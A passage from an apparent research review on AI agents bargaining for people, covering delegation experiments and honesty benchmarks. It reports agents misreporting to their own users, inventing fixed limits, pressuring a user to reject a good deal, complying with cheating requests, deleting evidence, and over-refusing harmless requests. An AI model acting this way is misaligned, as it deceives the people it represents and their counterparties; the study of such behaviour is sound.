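Speed also matters, because AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, whereas Miettinen and Vanberg have in mind summits that may be months apart. In a version of their model with frequent rounds, loopholes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a demand survives a round of length t with probability e^(−λt). In very short rounds almost every demand survives, so moderate demands can last in a group of any size. But if all the players make maximal demands, a deal requires all but one to have a loophole in the same short round, which almost never happens,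 so the expected value of the deal falls towards zero.

In a less extreme equilibrium, a deal needs only one loophole. As rounds become very short, the group keeps a share λn/(r + λn) of the gain, where n is the number of players, λ is the rate at which loopholes arise for each player, and r is the rate at which delay reduces the gain's value. With AI delegates, a loophole might arise when an owner checks in and relaxes her instructions. If delay reduces the value by 10% a week and each of three owners relaxes her limit about once a week, they keep 97% of the gain. If each does so about once every ten weeks, they keep 75%. Faster agents would not raise these shares, because agreement still depends on an owner relaxing her limit. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that their calculation assumes players can make new commitments as fast as the rounds follow one another. That may be unrealistic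 for governments, but software could do it easily.

### Which delegate a voting rule rewards

A principal with a veto may want a tough delegate even if no demand is binding. Harstad (2010), in *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, explains how the choice of delegate depends on the majority required. In his model, districts decide whether to carry out a public project and can compensate one another with payments. Each district sends a delegate, who may value the project more or less than the district does. The delegates bargain according to their own values, which everyone can see.

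A reluctant delegate gets better terms because the others have to give up more to win his agreement. For each unit by which he undervalues the project, his district pays one unit less. An enthusiastic delegate's district pays more, but he is more likely to end up in the winning coalition. When the required majority is small, districts may prefer enthusiasts, because the winning coalition can tax everyone outside it. As the required majority grows, there are fewer outsiders to tax and more partners to share with. Under unanimity every delegate's agreement is essential, so enthusiasm brings no advantage, and every district sends a delegate more reluctant than the district itself.

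As a result, worthwhile projects fail. If the districts in Harstad's model bargained for themselves, a unanimity rule would approve a project exactly when its total benefits exceeded its costs, so the failures come entirely from the choice of delegate. Brueckner, in *Unanimity Versus Consensus Bargaining Games*, also finds that strategic delegation under unanimity favours the status quo. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, cite related work by Manzini and Mariotti on an alliance that sends one delegate to negotiate with an outsider. In that work, the alliance picks a more aggressive delegate if its members decide by unanimity than if they decide by majority.

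In Harstad's account, districts hold back from appointing biased delegates because the bias can also harm the district. The negotiator may be a minister whose reluctance also affects decisions at home. If c measures this harm and is the same for every district, Harstad's equations imply that a share c/(1 + c) of the worthwhile projects goes ahead under unanimity. That share is three quarters when c is 3, one third when c is 0.5, and zero when c is zero.

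An AI delegate with a single task has no other decisions to distort, so a landowner can tell it to bargain as if her plot were worth 140 instead of 100 at almost no cost. This would push c towards zero. Projects would probably not disappear altogether, since Harstad's extreme result relies on having so many districts that no single delegate affects the outcome. In a smaller group, each principal has to consider that her own delegate might block the deal. Neighbours who cannot see an agent's instructions also have less reason to pay for its reluctance. If principals respond to these incentives, they should give tougher instructions when everyone has a veto than when a majority can decide. An experimenter could test this by changing only the voting rule.

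## What people tell a program to do when it bargains for them

In Harstad's model, principals work out which delegate would serve them best. Experimenters have tested whether real people demand more through a program than in person, though most of the programs were much simpler than today's AI agents.

### More generous offers, but more refusals

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented*, ran four online experiments of this kind. The first three used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. The players divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. They also played a version in which the proposer keeps her share even after a refusal, so she can be greedy without risk.

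Proposers who used a program offered slightly more than those who made the offer themselves. The difference was about 4% of the tickets and only just statistically significant. The difference among responders was far larger. When the researchers sent offers of only 2 or 3 tickets, 62% of responders playing in person accepted, while 39% of those who had to instruct a program beforehand told it to accept such offers.

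de Melo and colleagues interpret both results as a stronger concern for fairness, since a fair-minded person gives more and puts up with less. In a group that needs everyone's consent, however, the two effects work against each other, as they did in the voting experiments. Every refusal in these games cost the responder 2 or 3 tickets, because the fallback was zero. The responders were not holding out in the strict sense, since the game ended there and no better offer could follow.

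The fourth experiment had several rounds, so sellers could refuse an offer in the hope of a better one. Ninety-six people sold a batch of mobile phones, bargaining over the price, the warranty and the financing. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to them, and they got zero points if they made no deal. The buyer was a script whose first offer was worth 30 points to the seller and whose later offers never went above 140. Some sellers did the bargaining themselves, while the others trained a program to do it by marking how it should answer 21 sample offers, three for each of seven rounds.

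| Measure | In person | Through a program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tickets offered, out of 20 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Offers of 2 or 3 tickets accepted | 62% | 39% |
| The same, in a repeat with new participants | 60% | 45% |
| Phone sales agreed | 44% | 23% |
| Points conceded during the phone talks | 266 | 80 |
| Last demand in the phone talks, out of 760 | 307 | 484 |

The last two rows add up to the average opening demand, about 570 points in both groups. People who used a program didn't start by asking for more, but they came down less, and about half as many reached a deal. One likely reason is that sellers who bargained in person gave way after a series of poor offers, whereas those who filled in sample answers hadn't been through those rounds. The experiment cannot show whether holding firm helps sellers, because the buyer's script would not have improved its offers for anyone.

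Firm rules about fairness can block a sale. Suppose a buyer offers 390 for three landowners' plots. One owner insists on 150, and both neighbours have told their agents to take no less than 130, an equal share of the offer. The demands add up to 410, so the sale fails, even though two of the three owners asked only for an equal share. In person, the two neighbours might have complained and accepted 120 each.

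### Why deciding in advance might matter

de Melo and colleagues suggest that programming changes how people think about the choice. Someone who receives an offer of 3 tickets has to decide only whether 3 is better than nothing. Someone who writes a rule has to consider every offer from 0 to 20 and decide where to draw the line, and a norm such as equal division is an obvious guide.

They tested this explanation in their third experiment, with 300 people. One group played in person, another instructed a program, and a third used no program but filled in a form beforehand saying which offers they would accept, which economists call the strategy method. People who played in person accepted 60% of the low offers, compared with 45% for those who instructed a program and 46% for those who filled in the form. Deciding in advance was enough to produce the extra refusals, even without a program.

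This result also weakens a rival explanation, that using a program makes the other person feel remote. In the second experiment, people who used a program reported feeling more distant from their counterpart. Psychologists usually expect distance to make people less fair, but these participants followed a norm of fairness more closely. Concern for reputation is also an unlikely cause, since participants were anonymous and knew they would meet each counterpart at most once.

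The explanation fits responders better than proposers. A responder had to answer every possible offer, but a proposer entered only the offer she wanted to make, so the form did not force her to think through a range of cases. De Melo and colleagues do cite a review by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which found that deciding in advance raised both offers and refusals in ultimatum games. They also cite an experiment by Brandts and Charness that found no such effect in two other games.

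The same researchers later gave a somewhat different account of why programming changes behaviour. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) reports that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they would have if they had been driving. The research involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The researchers concluded that programming makes short-term selfish rewards less salient. On this account, people behave better because they are away from the temptation, even when they have only one case to decide.

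Under either explanation, the effect of setting rules in advance should depend on how an owner uses her AI agent. If she writes down her limits a week before the talks, she is in much the same position as the people who programmed their answers. If the agent sends each offer to her phone and waits for a reply, she is deciding case by case, and the effect should largely disappear.

### Sharing the cost of a common target

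Delegation can also make people more willing to pay for something the whole group needs. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people into groups of four and gave each person 40 coins, together worth £4. Each group had to pay 80 coins into a common fund over ten rounds. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that all four members would lose their remaining coins. The members could each pay 20 coins and keep 20 for certain, or each pay nothing and have a 50% chance of keeping 40, so both plans left them with 20 coins on average.

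Some people chose their own payment in each round. The others wrote rules for a program, which could respond to what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round and switch to a second set of rules once the fund reached a chosen level. They could not change these rules during the game. After the first game, each group learned that it would play a second, and the people with programs could rewrite their rules.

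The effect of delegation depended on which payments were allowed. When each payment had to be 0, 2 or 4 coins, groups that used programs paid more in both games. In the first game they paid an average of 92 coins, 12 more than the target. When people could also pay 1 or 3 coins, delegation made no significant difference to the total, but it made groups much less likely to reach the target. About half of the groups that used programs reached it, compared with 91% of those that played for themselves.

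Terrucha and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of precision. People who played in person often paid a lot early on and less as the target came within reach, but a program could not make corrections its owner had not foreseen, so some groups paid too much and others narrowly missed the target. After a failure, though, people who used programs raised their payments in the second game. This is a reason to let principals revise their instructions during a negotiation.

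By contrast, in an earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that people cooperated more and groups reached the target more often when people delegated. That game used larger groups and a 90% risk of loss, which gave people a much stronger reason to reach the target. Its participants also wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people did.

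Neither experiment gave anyone a veto. If one member paid nothing, the others could make up the difference, whereas nobody can replace a landowner's consent. The results do show that people don't automatically become greedier when a machine acts for them, and that well-meant instructions can fail if they are slightly wrong and can't be changed.

### Which tactics people would authorise

A principal could ask for a fair share and still let an agent lie to get it. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would authorise each of 17 bargaining tactics, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("certainly"). The tactics fell into five groups. The averages below come from the first study, of 741 people.

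| Group of tactics | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---:|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with a demand far above what one hopes to get | 5.2 |
| Withholding information | Hiding one's real bottom line | 5.1 |
| Positive emotion | Expressing sympathy for the opponent | 4.9 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating one's alternatives to a deal | 3.7 |
| Negative emotion | Showing anger to win a concession | 3.4 |

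Some participants imagined bargaining in person in an important negotiation, such as buying a house, while others imagined programming an agent to do it. Mell and colleagues combined withholding information, misrepresentation and negative emotion into a single measure of deception. It averaged 4.17 for people who imagined using an agent and 3.86 for those who imagined bargaining themselves, a small gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

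The gap came mainly from people with little experience of negotiating. Novices were less willing to deceive than experienced negotiators when they imagined bargaining in person, but nearly as willing when they imagined using an agent. Using an agent may therefore remove a reluctance that experienced negotiators have already lost. A second study, with 173 people, found a gap of similar size (4.00 against 3.74), but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

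A higher score does not necessarily mean more feigned objections. The tactic closest to feigning an objection is deliberately misrepresenting one's goals and interests, but the score also counts hiding one's bottom line, which most people accept. People in the two studies were also asked only what they would authorise, whereas other experimenters have observed whether people ask an AI to misreport a private fact.

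The tactics people authorise can change after a single negotiation. In *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), people instructed an agent using the same list, bargained for ten minutes with a computer opponent they took to be someone else's agent, and then revised their instructions. Tough opponents opened by demanding nearly everything and gave ground slowly, while fair ones proposed balanced splits. None of the opponents lied. After a tough opponent, the rating for misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 and the rating for negative emotion from 3.59 to 3.99. After a fair opponent, misrepresentation barely changed and negative emotion fell from 3.93 to 3.50. Whether the opponent was rude made no reliable difference.

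The 2020 paper gives the same averages for its third study, so the two papers appear to describe one experiment and should not count as separate evidence. Every participant instructed an agent, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people who bargain in person react to a tough opponent in the same way. But the result suggests how one aggressive agent could affect a whole group. Even if it makes extreme demands without lying, the neighbours may respond by letting their own agents bluff.

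### How people respond to someone else's program

How much a principal can gain by asking for more also depends on how the other side treats the agent. People tend to offer machines less. In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, proposers offered 7.3 tickets to a person but 6.3 to a program acting for a person.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied how people bargain with a current language model. In Osaka, 78 participants bargained over 100 points, either with each other or with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If the first offer was rejected, the responder made a counteroffer, and if that was rejected, the original proposer made a final offer. Each delay sharply reduced the points' value. The participants gave the model no instructions, so the experiment shows how people bargain against an AI agent rather than how they instruct one.

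In one version of the experiment, the agent's points went to nobody. In another, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid based on what an AI agent had earned against someone else. The researchers told participants how their own pay might be determined, but left them to infer that the points they gave an agent might go to another person. Human proposers initially offered an average of about 42 points to other people and 38 to the AI agent, whether or not a person could benefit from the agent's earnings.

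Responders were more likely to accept a low offer from the AI agent if its points might go to a person. When the agent offered them less than half, they accepted 98% of the time in that case and 86% of the time if its points went to nobody. They accepted 85% of unequal offers from other people. Almost all of the agent's opening offers were 40 points, and a responder could not gain by refusing one, because even winning all 100 points in the next stage would be worth only 40 to her. Refusing therefore served to punish the proposer, and people rarely did it when the agent's points might go to a person. The comparison rests on 255 decisions by 52 people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

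von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found a similar pattern among 1,198 people, who cared much more about a machine partner's payoff when they knew that a human would receive it. A landowner's agent always bargains for someone, so her neighbours may let it take more than they would allow a machine with nobody behind it. An agent that mentions its owner's needs could strengthen that effect, whether or not the needs are real.

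There is little evidence that people would think worse of an owner for having a machine refuse an offer. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge how socially appropriate various offers and refusals were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion. They judged a refusal by a language model acting for someone to be no less appropriate than the same refusal by a person, but they found it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer than a human's. Both attitudes could make impasse more likely, although the Osaka responders accepted unequal offers from people and from the AI agent at almost the same rate.

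### Why the results differ

The findings on fairness and deception conflict less than they appear to. De Melo and colleagues measured how people divided a prize, while Mell and colleagues mainly measured how people felt about ways of winning one. The same person could want an equal split and let an agent exaggerate to get it. The incentives also differed. Choices in the ultimatum and collective-risk games could affect what participants earned, but the 741-person survey asked people what they would do in an imaginary purchase, where neither honesty nor deception cost them any money.

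The form of the instructions also matters. The responder in the ultimatum game had to consider every possible offer, and the collective-risk result changed when the number of options increased from three to five. With a modern AI agent, an owner can write "get me a good price, but don't lose the sale". She doesn't have to decide whether she would accept 120 if a neighbour got 150, so that choice is left to the language model, and its tendencies may matter more than hers. Developers could restore some of the effect of advance rules by having the agent ask her about such cases before negotiations begin.

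Someone who sets fair rules before meeting anyone may change them after a bad first encounter, as the ten-minute negotiations suggest. The study of autonomous vehicles also found that personal experience influenced how people programmed their machines.

More recent work has begun to test language models as delegates in groups. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each privately knowing what the chips were worth to them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plans, and a delegate took the turn without asking for approval. Players could decline the help and move by themselves.

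Human-only groups in an earlier experiment realised an average of 54% of the possible gains, and groups with access to the delegate realised about 8 percentage points more. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. People playing alone had favoured cautious trades such as one-for-one swaps, while the model's proposals created more value for the two traders combined. Players who moved for themselves also gained more, so the model did not appear to create this value by exploiting them.

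Zhu and colleagues did not let players instruct the delegate, so players could not tell it to demand more than they would have asked for in person. No player could veto a deal for the whole group either, because a trade needed only one willing partner. The game does show that people can be reluctant to hand over control. About a third of players never let the delegate make a proposal for them. When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 19% picked the delegate and 44% picked the adviser, whose suggestions they could change or ignore.

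## Experiments in which people ask an AI to misreport for them

Some of the best evidence on feigned objections comes from a simpler task, in which people gain by misreporting a private fact. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people for false reports and let machines report for them.

### Reporting a die roll through a machine

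Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and had to report them. Each report paid the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60. Researchers have used versions of this task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory.

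In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a simple program. One group wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each face of the die. A second chose one of three sets of past reports to train it on: one honest, one sometimes inflated and one consisting only of sixes. A third gave it a goal by setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The two studies gave nearly the same results.

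| How people reported | Share who were honest | What cheating required |
|---|---:|---|
| In person | 95% | Entering a false number |
| By writing exact rules | about 75% | Entering a false number for at least one face |
| By choosing training data | about 50% | Picking a set with inflated reports |
| By setting a goal | about 15% | Turning the dial away from accuracy |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. They say a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Agne Kajackaite, an economist who did not take part in the research, gives a similar explanation in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. She says that lying damages people's self-image, and that the damage may be smaller when they only nudge someone else towards a lie.

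That explains why honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer, but not why it fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote exact rules. The researchers had not expected this drop, and a rule that turns every 1 into a 6 is as explicit as typing a 6. Perhaps some people feel less responsible when a machine makes the final report, or find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to enter several false numbers.

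The 15% figure for the dial probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because anyone who chose a setting even one notch away from full accuracy counted as a cheat. Still, the result held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and the differences between the groups remained when they compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The 95% figure may be unusually high, because the computer showed the rolls and participants could suspect that someone would check. Köbis and colleagues note that people report more honestly in this version than with a physical die. Nobody can check how attached a landowner is to her plot, so more than 5% of owners might lie about it in person.

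### Written instructions and the agents who receive them

People usually instruct today's AI agents in writing. In the third study, 390 participants reported the rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. Afterwards they said what they had expected each agent to report. Judged by those expectations, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote exact rules. Independent readers saw a request to cheat in 40% of the instructions, so some participants may have hinted at more cheating than they later admitted. One, for example, told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

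Participants did not ask the machine for more cheating than they asked of the human agent, though a fourth study, with 695 participants, found a small difference. People earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. Independent readers saw no difference in what the instructions asked for. Replacing exact rules with a dial therefore changed people's requests much more than knowing that the agent was a machine did.

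People and AI agents behaved very differently once they had the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task, and each carried out four sets of instructions. They could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the rates at which people and OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out fully dishonest instructions, which asked them to report only sixes or to declare no income. The last two rows of the table come from a further test by Köbis and colleagues that added newer models.

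| Agent | Die roll | Tax |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4, first test | 93% | 61% |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, further test | 98% each | over 58% each |
| Llama 3.3, further test | 79% | over 58% |

Differences in wording do not explain the gap. The researchers also gave people the instructions meant for machines and machines those meant for people, without telling either who the intended reader was, and the result was the same.

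In about 14% of the die-roll instructions, people asked for full cheating. At the rates in the table, human agents would make a fully false report for about 6 in every 100 principals, and GPT-4 would do so for about 13. Machine delegates could therefore roughly double the number of such reports even if people asked for cheating no more often.

In the tax task, the human agents often softened the lie. When a principal wanted to declare no income, 35% of the human agents' reports were fully honest, 39% declared part of the income and 26% declared none. GPT-4 was also fully honest in 35% of cases, but it declared part of the income in only 4% and none in 61%. A human agent might similarly tone down an owner's invented loss, which would leave more room for a deal.

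### Telling the model not to lie

Köbis and colleagues tested three messages meant to stop the models from cheating. The first, which GPT-4 had composed from values professed by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second was a statement that misreporting the die roll is dishonest. The third was an order not to misreport the rolls "under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the principal's request.

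GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the three messages in either place. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the request. Cheating was easier to prevent in the tax task, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar offence. Any message at the end of the request made every model except Llama 3.3 mostly honest in that task.

Someone who wants an AI to make a false report has no reason to tell it not to lie. A company that hosts negotiations could automatically add a ban on lying to every request, as the researchers did, but it would have to anticipate the lies. "Do not misreport the die roll" covered every way to cheat in the experiment, but an owner has far more ways to invent a loss.

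### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of later models use other tasks, so they show only indirectly whether compliance has changed. One of them, Scale Labs' *MASK*, records what a model says is true when asked neutrally, then pressures it to say something else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lied in about 28% of cases, GPT-4o in 40% and Llama 3.3 in 48%. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, lied in 5% when it could reason before answering. Reasoning may explain part of that improvement, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 28% of cases without it and 18% with it.

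Whether a model goes along with wrongdoing also depends heavily on the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat on the die roll, but in *I must delete the evidence* (2026) it consistently refused to delete evidence of fraud and violence at a fictional company. In the same test, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always deleted the evidence, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so nine times out of ten. A model that refuses to cover up a crime may therefore still exaggerate how attached a landowner is to her plot.

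*DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments. Two almost never refused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused outright in 47% of cases, and when it complied, it nearly always named the fallacy it was using. An agent that labelled its own arguments as fallacious would be of little use to a holdout. But Opus refused less often when the claim was disputed (39%) than when it was factual (54%), and an owner's claim about what a plot means to them is closer to the disputed kind because it is hard to disprove.

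Models sometimes refuse requests that are not wrong. Pattison and Manuali (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible. In most cases, the models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but refused anyway. If developers made negotiating agents more cautious about suspicious objections, owners with unusual but sincere objections could suffer too.

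*DecepEval* (2026) tested nine frontier models, and all of them deceived more when they had an inducement. Some that were comparatively honest without an inducement became more deceptive than other models when they had one. Deception was less common in software tasks, where a computer could check the work, than in medical, legal and financial ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether eighteen models would deny customers something the models knew the customers were owed. The tendency to do so varied widely between model families, and training aimed at honesty reduced it.

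The test closest to a feigned objection is in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which language models bargained with each other to buy and sell groceries over six rounds. The prompts gave each agent a role, a price limit and the rules, and a deal was always possible. In one exchange, a seller that could accept $1.29 asked for $1.95 and described this as a 1% markup over cost. Another model rated the agents' honesty about their limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. Outright lies were rare, but Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only about 1.0 when it alone knew both limits, and GPT-5.5 about 1.2.

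Misleading the other side was not profitable in these talks. The agent that knew both limits consistently got less than half of the gain, although bargaining theory predicts it would get most. Training the agents to earn more improved their deals and made them less honest. A company that sells negotiating agents and trains them on the prices they obtain could therefore make them more deceptive without intending to.

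### From a die roll to a veto

An owner who would happily sell for 130 would be lying if she told her neighbours that the sale would harm her. If she instead tells an agent to get the best price it can, she doesn't have to lie herself, because the agent may invent the loss for her. Köbis and colleagues mention the similar case of Rytr, a writing tool marketed as a way to produce compelling reviews. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against its maker because the tool turned vague requests into specific false claims.

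Human agents' refusals protect the group only if owners would otherwise have used human agents. A landowner who replaces her lawyer with a language model may lose someone who would have refused to state a false loss or would have toned it down. If she would otherwise have spoken for herself, the main restraint she loses is her own discomfort with lying. Owners might also seek out agents that lie. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent by its past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But in both the written die-roll study and the tax study, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

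The agents in the experiments were given the true die rolls or income, so they could recognise a lie. An agent that negotiates over land knows only what the owner tells it about the plot's value to her. If she falsely says that the plot is worth 160 to her, the agent will pass on the claim even if it would refuse to lie or lying is banned. She has to state the lie herself, but only to a machine. People cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, according to an experiment by Cohn and colleagues that *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites.

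The die-roll task has no opponent, no bargaining and no risk of impasse. Higher reports always paid more, at the researchers' expense. In a negotiation, by contrast, a false objection takes money from neighbours, who may doubt it or invent losses of their own, and the deal can collapse as a result.

In the earlier land sale, an owner who pretended her plot was worth 160 to her could get 170, leaving 110 for each neighbour. If two owners make the same claim, the plots together appear to be worth 420, more than the buyer's 390, and the sale fails. If owners lied as often as people cheated on the die roll, fewer than 1% of sales would fail at the 5% rate for people who reported in person. That would rise to 16% at the 25% rate for people who gave an AI exact rules, and to half at the 50% rate for people who chose its training data.

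If owners lied at the 85% rate found with the goal dial, 94% of sales would fail. Owners who cared only about money and understood the risk would lie less often, because once each neighbour is more than two-thirds likely to invent a loss, an owner earns more on average by telling the truth.

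## Agents that present a user's wishes as fixed limits

An agent can misrepresent an owner's position even when she has been honest with it, because it writes the messages her neighbours read. If it presents her flexible wish as a fixed limit, the neighbours may face a holdout she never asked for. But many language models concede quickly and reveal too much, which makes such holdouts less likely.

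### The same negotiation with and without a user

Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations between pairs of AI agents, using seven games and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Three games were sales in which the agents negotiated only the price. The other four covered a freelance contract, the division of $100, and two collections of objects that each side valued differently.

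In half of the runs, neither agent had a user, and each worked from a written description of what its side wanted. In the other half, only one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The user held the private information, gave instructions at the start, answered questions during the talks and had to approve the final deal. The user could not see the agents' messages to each other.

The side with the user received 13.7% higher payouts on average. Its agents opened with more extreme offers (by 0.30 standard deviations) and made smaller concessions (by 0.37). They also held out for longer, making 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. Payouts rose by 36% in the simplest sale and 26% in the division of $100, where a better deal for one side is a worse one for the other. Payouts did not reliably improve in the two games with several kinds of object, where both sides can gain by trading.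 These averages include failed negotiations, so the better terms at least made up for any deals lost to tougher bargaining.

Preference hardening occurred in 2.92% of runs without a user and 17.35% of runs with one. In one run, the user called its goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to make up a tougher one. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable".

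The simulated users probably did not cause this, because their standing instructions told them never to turn a soft target into a strict limit. Another language model counted the cases by comparing what each user had said with what the agent told the other side. Its judgments closely matched a human reader's on a sample of 20 negotiations.

Some of the increase may come from agents having more opportunities to misstate a user's wishes. In the simplest sale, a seller's agent without a user was told only what the item cost and that more profit was better, so it had few wishes to present as fixed limits. A user who talks to the agent also mentions targets and second-best options, and longer talks give the agent more chances to misstate them. Pan and colleagues do not separate these effects from a change in the agent's tendency to misstate wishes. The distinction may matter little for a landowner,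 since she will normally talk to her agent too.

An agent can also persuade its own user to hold out. In one negotiation over camping supplies, an agent proposed a split worth 16 points to its user, who would get 5 points without a deal. When the other side accepted, the agent told the user that the deal "falls short of your acceptable minimum of 19 points" and leaned towards rejecting it, although the game had given her no such minimum. She refused the deal. This is a single case, but the refusal was a true holdout, because the deal was better than her fallback and she was hoping for more.

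### Instructions and mere presence

To find out what made the difference, Pan and colleagues varied how much the user took part. A passive user handed over the private information at the start and afterwards replied only "I'll leave it to you". Another gave normal instructions at the start and then became passive.

They also counted misconduct, including false reports to the user, invented deadlines and false statements to the other side about earlier offers. They left preference hardening out of this count because it can be a legitimate bargaining tactic.

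| The user's part in the talks | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Instructions at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

A passive user brought no gain in payout, so the better deals depended on what users told their agents. Much of the misconduct appeared even with a passive user. For example, misconduct towards the user was about 60% as common with a passive user as with an active one. The paper gives no hardening rate for passive users, so it does not show whether an owner's presence alone makes an agent overstate her limits.

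Some of this misconduct makes agents concede too early. One user told its agent to ask for $42 before accepting $43. The agent accepted $43 at once, then reported that the other side had "held firm". A user who relies on such false reports might settle for too little or refuse a reasonable offer.

Letting users read the agents' conversation did not reduce misconduct towards them. In a further test with four of the models, misconduct occurred in 13.9% of runs when the user could read everything and 13.4% when the user could not. These users were simulated, and a person might be better at catching a false report. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%.

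### Why a false limit may earn nothing

Pan and colleagues also measured how closely each tactic was associated with an agent's payout, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The typical figure was 0.39 for extreme opening offers, 0.18 for small concessions and 0.08 for preference hardening. An agent could therefore have gained most of the benefit by opening high and staying flexible. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements, and that the parties' actual priorities mattered less.

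A limit wins concessions only if the other side believes it, and the agents in these games could not check each other's limits. But the weak correlation does not prove that hardening is useless. If agents mostly harden in talks that are already going badly, hardening could help them and still correlate only weakly with payouts.

A false limit can also prevent a deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation in which Claude Sonnet 5, playing a seller, falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that its cost was higher than the price offered. It then refused a price at which both would have profited, and they made no trade. The seller had no user, so nobody had asked it to bluff.

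In a group where everyone has a veto, false limits can be incompatible with each other as well as with the buyer's offer. Suppose each of the three landowners' agents independently presents 150 as a fixed minimum, at the rates Pan and colleagues measured, and then keeps to it. Two such agents are enough to block the sale. They would block about 0.25% of sales at the rate measured without a user and 8% at the rate measured with one. In a group of ten where any two false limits are incompatible, the figures would be about 3% and 54%.

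Those figures show how the problem could grow with the size of the group, but they are not forecasts. All the games had only two parties, and the paper does not report how many negotiations failed. It also does not report whether agents stuck to the limits they had invented, which matters because an agent that calls 150 non-negotiable but accepts 130 a minute later does no lasting harm.

The experiment also had no people bargaining for themselves or for others, so it cannot show that AI agents overstate limits more often than people do. A lawyer may well also claim to have no authority to accept less. Pan and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which human negotiators bargained differently depending on the involvement of the people they represented.

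### How training on payoffs teaches firmness

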